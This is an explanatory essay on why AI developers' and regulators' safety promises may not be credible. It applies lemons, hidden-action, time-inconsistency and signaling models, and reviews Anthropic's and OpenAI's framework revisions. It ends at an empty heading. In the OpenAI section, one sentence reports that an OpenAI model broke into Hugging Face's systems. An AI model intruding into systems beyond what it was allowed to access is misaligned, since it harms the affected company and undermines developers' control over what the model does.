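# Making AI safety commitments credible when the parties cannot observe each other

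## Why a sincere safety promise may not be believed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and misuse, and hold a model back if the tests go badly. Many collect these promises in a safety framework, a published policy that states which risks the company tests for, its thresholds, and what it will do when a model crosses one. Governments also make promises, chiefly to enforce the rules and guard the secrets they learn in the process. Many of these promises are backed only by the word of whoever made them. The US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and leaves legislation for later.

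A *credible commitment* is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when the time comes, keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. A cynical developer can therefore make a credible promise if breaking it would ruin the company, and a sincere developer may still not be believed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to build safely cannot credibly promise to keep up its standards without outside enforcement, because its shareholders may later press it to cut corners.

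### Who promises what to whom

The parties that matter here are AI developers, the regulators who write and enforce rules for them, and the public, meaning users of AI systems and anyone else those systems might harm.

| Party | What it promises the others | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | To the public and regulators: to test honestly, and to hold back a model that fails. To rival developers: not to gain time by skipping safety work. | How much rivals spend on safety; whether the regulator will enforce evenly and keep secrets; to some extent, how risky their own models are. |
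| Regulators | To the public: to check developers and punish breaches. To developers: to treat them alike and protect confidential material. | Test results that a developer keeps to itself; shortcuts inside the company; what the company will do once caution becomes expensive. |
| The public | To developers: to pay for care and to leave a firm that cheats. To regulators: to go on supporting them. | Whether a product is safe; whether anyone ran the tests; whether the regulator is looking. |

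The public's side of the bargain is unwritten, but a developer that spends money on safety is counting on it. The table also lists developers as partly ignorant of their own products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures hard to predict, so an over-confident company can spend too little on safety without deceiving anyone.

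Regulators also struggle to make credible promises. An inspector who has read a company's secrets can leak or exploit them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem that parties cannot credibly commit not to exploit information once they have it. A government also cannot easily bind its successor. A 2023 US executive order required companies that build powerful models to share safety details with the government. The next administration revoked the federal safety requirements in January 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

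The gaps in the table have different sources. *Hidden information* is what one party knows about itself and the others do not, such as its aims or its model's capabilities. *Hidden action* is conduct that others cannot observe, such as skipping a safety test. *Time inconsistency* occurs when the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, so it is unhelpful to call them all "lack of trust", as people tend to do.

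### Hidden information: the market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of hidden information, using the example of a used-car market where sellers know a car's quality and buyers do not. Suppose quality *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. An owner values the car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of *p*/2, which a buyer values at 0.75*p*, so no buyer will pay *p*. The same is true at any other price, so no cars are sold.

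In a simple AI example, users value a product from a careful developer at 100 and one from a careless developer at 40. Half the firms are careful, but users cannot tell which, so they pay the average, 70. Care costs a firm 30, so a careful firm keeps 40 and a careless firm keeps 70. If users could tell them apart, the careful firm would sell at 100 and keep 70, while the careless firm would keep 40. Care adds 60 in value at a cost of 30, but it reduces a firm's profit when users cannot observe it.

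Starting with more careful firms does not help. If a share *s* of firms is careful, users pay 40 + 60*s*. A careless firm keeps all of that, and a careful firm keeps 30 less, whatever *s* is. Firms therefore drop care one after another until the price falls to 40, and everyone is left with a product worth 40 when one worth 70 after costs was available.

The example differs from Akerlof's model in one respect. His cars are either good or bad, and the owners of good ones withdraw from the market. Developers choose how careful to be, so the careful ones may become careless instead of leaving. Once the price has fallen to 40, a firm that stays careful out of conviction keeps only 10 per sale, while its careless rivals keep 40. It could survive if its other costs stayed below 10 per sale, though it would have far less money than its rivals for building the next AI model. Akerlof also observed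 that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

Real users do not follow the arithmetic exactly. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants work through three kinds of task over ten rounds, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round, participants could do the task themselves or hand it to an AI system from a pool of ten. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad and how much participants learned about them. Without any information, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. When people could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided the bad systems well enough to offset a doubling in their number. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems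 that were right nine times in ten, and lost around a fifth of what they could have earned.

The researchers fixed the supply of good and bad systems, so the experiment tests only buyers' behavior and does not show whether careful firms give up. It does suggest that users may not even apply the discount for average quality that the lemons model assumes, in which case carelessly made products can keep selling even when the market is full of them.

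When sellers have information that buyers lack, buyers need evidence that does not depend on the seller's word. If quality were easy to prove, good firms would prove it, and buyers could infer that firms offering no proof were worse. Erlei and colleagues note that this often fails in practice, because sellers choose favourable benchmarks and hide bad news. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences. Another remedy is the costly signal, an act that a careless firm would find too expensive to copy.

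### Hidden action: who checks, and who checks the checker

Even if everyone knows that a developer is well-intentioned, it can still skip a safety test when a rival is about to release, and people outside the company would not see that it had.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built a formal model of this with the same three parties as the table above. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The model belongs to evolutionary game theory, which means that nobody calculates a perfect strategy; people copy whoever is doing better. Let compliance cost the developer *c*, let the punishment for a developer caught cheating be *u*, and let *x* be the share of users who adopt and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. Complying then pays only if

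*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*.

If compliance costs 30, the punishment is 50 and all users adopt the product, more than 60% of regulators must enforce the rules for honesty to be the better choice. If only half of users adopt it, even full enforcement is not enough, because the punishment in the model applies only to products that people use.

Regulators in the basic model have no reason to enforce the rules. Writing rules and building tools to catch cheats costs them money, and punishing a cheat costs more, but they are funded whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce. Regulators who slack off therefore do better, and others copy them. The share who enforce, *z*, falls towards zero, and developers stop complying too. Raising the fine does not help when no regulator imposes it. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that widespread trust in safe AI cannot be achieved while nobody can distinguish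 regulators who do their job from those who cut corners.

This bleak result depends heavily on the assumption that enforcement burdens the regulator and brings it no benefit. That assumption fits a private audit firm, which the researchers partly have in mind, better than a public agency that has to answer for a disaster. Still, the model shows that "the regulator will check" is itself a promise about conduct the public cannot see.

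The remedy for hidden action is to monitor the developer and attach consequences to what is found. A reassuring reputation may even make the problem worse by leading users to monitor less. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring and finds, in its model of users and AI creators, that users must stop short of full trust to avoid risk. On that definition, users who trust a developer completely stop monitoring it, which removes the only risk the developer faced in skipping a test.

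### Time inconsistency: January's promise in June

A safety promise may not be believed even when everything is visible. For example, a developer announces in January that it will pause in June if its new model fails a certain safety test. Everybody can observe the test, its result and what the developer does next. If the model fails, the developer would lose 50 by pausing, in sales and ground to competitors, but only 20 by breaking its word, through bad press and annoyed regulators. It would therefore carry on, and since anyone can work this out in January, nobody believes the promise.

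The developer also loses when its promise isn't believed. Suppose that a believed promise would have brought it 40 in January, say in contracts with cautious customers, and that the model had an even chance of failing. Keeping the promise would then cost 25 on average, leaving the developer 15 ahead, so it would gladly bind itself in January if it could. By June, though, it would have the 40 whether or not it kept the promise, and only the 50 and the 20 would still affect its decision. Customers foresee this, so the developer never gets the 40.

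Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the problem its standard form, with governments in mind. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that no one builds on a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, but once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People know this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams.

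Their mathematics isolates what goes wrong. Call what people do today *x₁* and what they do tomorrow *x₂*, and call the policymaker's choices today and tomorrow *π₁* and *π₂*. Social welfare *S* depends on all four. A policymaker who waits until tomorrow to choose *π₂* will pick the value at which

(∂*S*/∂*x₂*)(∂*x₂*/∂*π₂*) + ∂*S*/∂*π₂* = 0.

Someone choosing the best plan today would add one more term to the left-hand side:

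(∂*x₁*/∂*π₂*) × [∂*S*/∂*x₁* + (∂*S*/∂*x₂*)(∂*x₂*/∂*x₁*)].

The factor ∂*x₁*/∂*π₂* measures how people change their behaviour today because of what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow. The policymaker makes the promise only to produce that change. Once tomorrow comes, today's behaviour is in the past, so the extra term drops out and a different policy looks best. For the developer, *π₂* is the decision to pause in June and *x₁* is what customers and regulators did in January.

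The policymaker in this account is competent and weighs the whole future at every step, so Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia is not the cause. The problem can also arise with a well-meaning ruler and a united society, which Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, singled out as the surprising part of the result. This is why a developer's assurances of good faith, however genuine, do so little here. The remedy is to change the developer's incentives in June, by making a breach cost more than 50 or a pause cost less than 20, or to take the decision out of its hands. A reputational bond, the future profit or standing that a firm would forfeit if found out, raises the cost of a breach.

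Both numbers in the example are guesses, but there is some evidence about their real size. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company with such bills would presumably find a long pause very expensive. As for the other number, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways that some observers saw as a weakening, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose a consequence. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, which Semafor reported under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". That resembles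 the decision in June, except that Anthropic rewrote its promise instead of breaking it.

Anthropic is not the only developer to have revised its commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and classed 75% of the changes as weakening or removing a commitment. This makes it hard to treat a published framework as a fixed promise. The figure is uncertain, though, because language models did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently. The study also cannot establish that temptation drove the changes, since a developer may drop a commitment because experience showed it to be useless.

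### Why one remedy will not do for all three

The clearest argument for keeping these problems apart comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasoned that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He found two convincing explanations for why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one, private information and commitment problems.

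Private information makes sincere promises hard to believe because the side that has it also has a reason to lie. Before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than Russia's leaders believed. Proving this might have won them concessions, but Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. AI developers are in a similar position when proving their safety claims would reveal trade secrets.

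Commitment problems arise even when nobody has anything to hide. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and both know this. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to hold fire. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive the first encounter.

Fearon illustrates the same logic with two states that dispute a prize worth 1. State A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.3 if state B does, so B's chance of winning when it strikes first is 0.7. Each state loses 0.2 by fighting. A will therefore stay peaceful only if it gets more than 0.6 of the prize (0.8 − 0.2), and B only if it gets more than 0.5 (0.7 − 0.2). These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both, although both would do better with an enforceable peace.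 Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this extreme, and thinks they more commonly narrow the range of divisions that both sides would accept.

Opening the developer's books in June would not make its promise to pause more credible, because everyone already knew that pausing would cost it 50 and breaking the promise only 20. Raising the cost of a breach to 60 would give it a reason to pause, but only if someone runs the test honestly. A developer that quietly weakens the test never has to pause or visibly break its promise. An inspector who watched the test could prevent this but would still learn little about what the developer intends to do with its next model.

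### When the promise depends on rivals

How much a company loses by pausing depends heavily on what its competitors do. Askell and two colleagues, all working at OpenAI at the time, examine this problem. Companies ordinarily make safe products because of customers, liability law and regulation, and the researchers argue that each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the product, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators lack the detailed understanding needed to write good rules. Because there is also a reward for being first, a company that cuts its safety work moves up in the race, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all done so, their positions are roughly what they were before and every product is riskier. Responsible development is therefore a collective action problem, since each company would prefer the outcome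 in which all of them took care.

In the simplest case there are two companies, and each one either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating makes sense when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

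The five factors that favour cooperation can be read off this line:

- High Trust: a higher *p*.
- Shared Upside: a higher *a*, so that there is more to gain from mutual care.
- Low Exposure: a higher *b*, so that being the only careful company hurts less.
- Low Advantage: a lower *c*, so that exploiting a careful rival pays less.
- Shared Downside: a lower *d*, so that a race without safety looks worse to everyone.

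Suppose a company's payoff is 60 if both companies cooperate (*a*), 10 if it cooperates alone (*b*), 70 if it defects alone (*c*) and 30 if both defect (*d*). Defecting is then better whatever the other company does, so trust doesn't help. Trust matters once the payoffs change. If customers leave a firm that is visibly more careless than its rival, so that *c* drops to 50, cooperating is better for a company that is more than two-thirds sure the other will cooperate. If some support for the lone careful firm also raises *b* to 20, the company only needs to be more than half sure.

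Askell and colleagues assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they concede that this may not hold, since latecomers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes. They also note that pharmaceutical companies have not competed by cutting safety further and further, even though speed is valuable in that industry too. They think the most likely reason is that regulation and liability have raised the minimum level of safety. Finally, they note that modeling the competition as a single round makes the prospects look worse than they are, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

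By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying publicly that the frontier should move more slowly, which might suggest that *p* had risen, but the structure had not changed much. According to *Who Can Say No?*, each company can slow only itself, and in the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. In it, two evenly matched firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, but race beyond that point.

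In all these models, the players can see whether the other side cooperated. Askell and colleagues list this as a weakness of their analysis. In practice, companies can invest in safety to any degree, and they can fall short without meaning to. If the agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, which leaves the other companies with nothing definite to respond to.

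## Wording a promise so that a breach can be seen

Outsiders can catch a developer breaking a promise only if the developer has said beforehand what would count as a breach. A promise to hold back a dangerous model must specify the trigger, the test that shows whether the trigger has occurred, who judges the result, what the developer must then do, the deadline for doing it, what the developer must publish, and how it may change the promise. If the developer leaves any of these open, it can decide it later in its own favour, for example by picking an easy test or, without a deadline, by postponing action indefinitely.

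*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can support or undermine. Many AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways of telling who lived up to them. "An outside team will spend two weeks attacking each model before we release it" is a verifiable claim, but no conduct would clearly contradict "We take safety seriously." Much of the paper concerns ways of producing the evidence, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and records that an auditor can follow, but these help little when the promise is vague. An auditor hired to check that a company is "responsible" has to invent the standard herself, and the company can then dispute it.

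### If-then commitments

The leading AI companies have mostly written their safety promises as if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability or risk appears. Karnofsky (2024) explains how to write one in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He is an advocate of the idea. He worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and encouraged companies to adopt it, but he also discusses its weaknesses at length.

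Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. In his main example, a model crosses it if it can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, he specifies that the amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should not deploy or even keep the model.

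People can agree on such a promise while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who expects these models next year will think the promise will soon lead to real precautions, while someone who never expects them will think it requires little more than some testing.

Testing is the hard part because nobody can responsibly run the most direct experiment, which is to give amateurs the model and some equipment and see whether they can build the weapon. Researchers can instead set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, much more cheaply, quiz the model on biology. A quiz is far easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on it is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

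Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the tripwire. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a buffer, so that a model that only just set off the test would still need about six times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better methods) to become dangerous. It planned to test again at every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly stayed below the line in one test should have faced the next before it became dangerous.

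### Rewriting the Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. In AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below certain thresholds.

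A breach would be hard to prove. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. The strong promise applies only "in the extreme", and nobody has said what counts as extreme. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. The signatories added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not say who should be able to make that assessment.

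The table below rewrites the pledge for one danger, biological weapons. The trigger is Karnofsky's, and the other details are illustrative. Each row adds a term that removes a way of dodging the promise.

| What it settles | Wording | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "We will hold back any model that gives an amateur with $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of making a biological weapon of mass destruction." | Decide afterwards that the danger was tolerable |
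| Test | "We will presume that a model can do this if volunteers who use it, with its safeguards off, finish at least twice as many of ten set laboratory tasks as volunteers who do not." | Choose an easy test, or object that nobody can measure the danger |
| Judge | "Evaluator E will run the trial on our most capable version, and we may not replace E before it reports. An unfinished trial counts as a failure." | Grade its own work, or stall |
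| Action | "If the model fails, we will neither release it nor train it further until E repeats the trial with the safeguards on and finds that users of the model finish less than 10% more tasks than the others." | Announce safeguards without showing that they work |
| Deadline | "E will finish the trial before any release. We will stop training within seven days of a failure." | Remain forever about to act |
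| Publication | "E will publish the model's name, the date and the verdict within 30 days, and in any case before release." | Fail in private |
| Change | "We may tighten this promise at any time. We will announce any other change six months ahead, with reasons, and it will not apply to a model already in training." | Rewrite the promise just as it begins to cost something |

An outsider now needs only the release date and the evaluator's website to detect a breach, and doesn't have to settle how dangerous the model is. If the company releases the model on March 1 and the evaluator has not published a passing verdict by then, the company has broken its promise. Without the rule that an unfinished trial counts as a failure, a developer facing slow or muddled tests could carry on indefinitely, because nobody would have shown that the trigger had occurred.

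Some breaches would remain hidden. The company could go on training a failed model in private, and only people with access to its computers could tell. It could also hand over a weakened version for testing. The rewritten pledge is also much narrower than the original, which covers every severe risk in one sentence, so a company could keep the new version and still release a model that was very good at hacking into banks.

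### Why no promise can cover everything

Adding detail to a promise helps only up to a point, because nobody can list every danger or foresee every test. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some circumstances uncovered, as practically all contracts do. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) focused on who decides what happens in those circumstances. They called this power the residual right of control and assigned it to the asset's owner, who may use the asset in any way the contract does not rule out. A developer owns its models, so under a voluntary policy it also decides every case the policy does not cover and can treat a gap in the wording as permission.

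The same branch of economics distinguishes what people can observe from what they can prove to a third party such as a court. Engineers at a rival company may be quite sure that a developer rushed its tests. Unless the promise names a test and a date, they will struggle to prove this to anyone without their expertise, and nobody can then penalize the developer for it.

Precise promises also have drawbacks. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round three days late, that the delay had allowed better tests, and that it was extending the interval to six months. Anthropic may well be right that the old rule led to rushed work, but it also responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed. Outsiders can debate this change only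 because the original rule specified an interval.

A developer can also work out from a precise rule how little it has to do to comply. Under the rewritten Seoul pledge, a model passes if its users finish 1.9 times as many tasks as the other volunteers. A developer could reach that figure by making the model worse at the ten tasks in the trial while leaving the rest of its biological knowledge intact. A standard such as "adequate safeguards" is harder to game this way, but only because nobody can tell when a developer has failed to meet it.

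A right to revise lets a developer drop a rule that has stopped making sense, but it also has a drawback. The earlier example of a promise made in January and tested in June illustrates it. If the developer could bind itself completely, it would gain 40 from customers who believed it and lose 25 on average by pausing, for a net gain of 15. Now suppose that one failure in five is a false alarm of a kind that nobody could have described in January. A rigid promise makes the developer pause for these too. If someone could excuse it from pausing for the false alarms alone, its average loss would fall to 20 and its net gain would rise to 20.

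But whoever grants the excuses may grant too many. Let *g* be the share of real alarms after which the developer gets permission to carry on. Customers who know this will value the promise at only 40(1 − *g*), and the developer will pause only in the remaining cases, so its gain is

40(1 − *g*) − 20(1 − *g*) = 20(1 − *g*).

A revisable promise beats the rigid one only if *g* is below a quarter. A developer that approves its own revisions will be tempted to excuse itself whenever rewriting the promise would hurt it less than pausing, which pushes *g* towards 1 and the value of the promise towards zero. The model is crude because it assumes that customers know *g*, but it suggests that a right to revise is worth having only when a fairly strict outsider controls it.

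### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of any such promise. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the next level's safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, describes the original pledge similarly.

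The pledge survived until 2026, but Anthropic changed much of what surrounded it. In October 2024 it replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also gave up the sixfold buffer, saying that nobody could yet estimate one with confidence. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that level had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of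 catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

With version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company withdrew the general pledge. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

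- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

That leaves out the case people probably worry about most, a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and will then use its own judgment.

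Anthropic gave several reasons for revising the policy in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

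In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. The wording gives the critics a good case, because by Anthropic's own account the earlier policy committed it to act "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models became dangerous enough to need the hardest safeguards. If the pledge depended on that hope, Anthropic should have included that condition in it.

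To its credit, the company announced the change. It points out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. Outsiders would have found that much harder to detect.

Version 3.0 also contains new promises that an outsider can check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which describes its models' dangers and its precautions, every three to six months, so anyone can see if one is late. About once a year, an outside reviewer will assess whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Except in the two situations where it still promises a delay, Anthropic could go ahead with a dangerous model, explain why in a report published on time, and still comply with its policy.

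By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and the changelog in version 3.4 shows how hard it is to define even one trigger. The promises to delay and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted report both depend on whether a model is "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it added that a model would not qualify if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them.

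Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend of this kind might well stay steady. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each clarification may fairly describe what the company meant all along, but each also ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner, and Anthropic itself chose between the readings.

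Other revisions gave outsiders somewhat more control. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust has less say over the policy itself, because the board only has to consult it before approving changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so anyone relying on the old one may get no warning.

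### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. When it published the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

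Karnofsky recommends that early voluntary commitments contain an escape clause, because a promise that only careful companies keep can let careless ones take the lead. An exception that a company states in advance also misleads people less than a pledge it withdraws later.

METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky reproduces, is much more demanding than OpenAI's. Before using METR's exception, a developer must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe, and help governments to impose limits on every developer, including itself. OpenAI's conditions require the company to admit that it has changed its requirements, but not that anything has become unsafe. Using METR's exception would be embarrassing and might bring in regulators, which gives a developer a reason to avoid it.

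Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused on this clause. The clause does badly on the seven points above. OpenAI decides whether a rival's system is high-risk, whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and whether its own adjustment adds meaningful risk. It has set no deadline for acknowledging a change. The requirement it would be adjusting is also unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by one critic, calls the standard for models with high capabilities "super vague", since OpenAI asks only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders cannot see that OpenAI has lowered a requirement if they cannot tell what it was.

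The condition about staying more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose five developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the same clause in their policies, and a sixth releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 3. Each of the five may now drop to 4 and still be more protective than the sixth. Each can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own step adds little to a danger that already exists, although the five steps together may add a great deal. Anthropic worried that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, the most careless one could also determine how far the others lower their safeguards.

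In August 2026 OpenAI started rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI thought one model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Another had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and safeguards, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A developer can thus use its right to revise a promise to make it stricter, even when that requires more computing. But OpenAI did so after a serious incident, when weaker rules would have been hard to defend.

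On September 28, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework to codify this. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as an "aspirational north star". This is a goal, so failing to meet it would not breach a promise.

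OpenAI has since proposed rules that several companies would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a machine-assisted news summary from December, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before pushing AI past each of a series of limits. OpenAI suggested judging when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. It did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the first check.

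## Showing intentions through costly actions

A careful developer and a careless one can publish the same precisely worded promise. To tell them apart before the promise falls due, outsiders have to look at what each is willing to give up. Economists call a party's privately known character its *type*. A sacrifice works as a costly signal only if a developer of the other type would lose too much by copying it.

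### How a delay can separate the careful from the careless

Spence (1973) worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling*, using the case of employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. In his main example, education doesn't improve anyone's work, but able people find it easier. Employers who pay graduates more therefore attract able applicants, because less able people don't find the extra pay worth the effort of getting a degree.

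A developer can use delay in the same way. Suppose outsiders believe that a developer is careful if it holds a finished model back for *t* months, and that being believed is worth 100 to it. If it releases the model sooner, they assume it is careless and it gains nothing. Each month of delay costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 25. The careful developer will wait if

100 − 10*t* ≥ 0, so *t* ≤ 10,

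and the careless one will not bother if

100 − 25*t* ≤ 0, so *t* ≥ 4.

Any delay between 4 and 10 months meets both conditions. The result is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types of developer act differently, so observers can tell them apart. If a month of delay cost both developers 10, both would be willing to wait up to 10 months, and outsiders would learn nothing from a delay.

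The value of being believed can differ between the types too. Let it be *W* for the careful developer and *W′* for the careless one, with monthly costs *k* and *k′*. A delay then separates them if

*W′*/*k′* ≤ *t* ≤ *W*/*k*.

A careless developer might value trust more, for example because regulators who trust it will stop checking. If being believed is worth 300 to it, it will wait up to 12 months. That is longer than the careful developer will wait, so no length of delay would show which developer is careful, even though their monthly costs still differ.

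Between 4 and 10 months, the delay a developer needs to look careful depends on what outsiders expect. If they expect eight months, a developer that waits five looks careless, even though no careless developer would have waited that long. The careful developer would prefer a delay of just over four months, which leaves it with almost 60. It might do even better if nobody could signal. If 70% of developers were careful and outsiders treated all of them as average, it would get 70 without waiting.

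### Why the costs should differ

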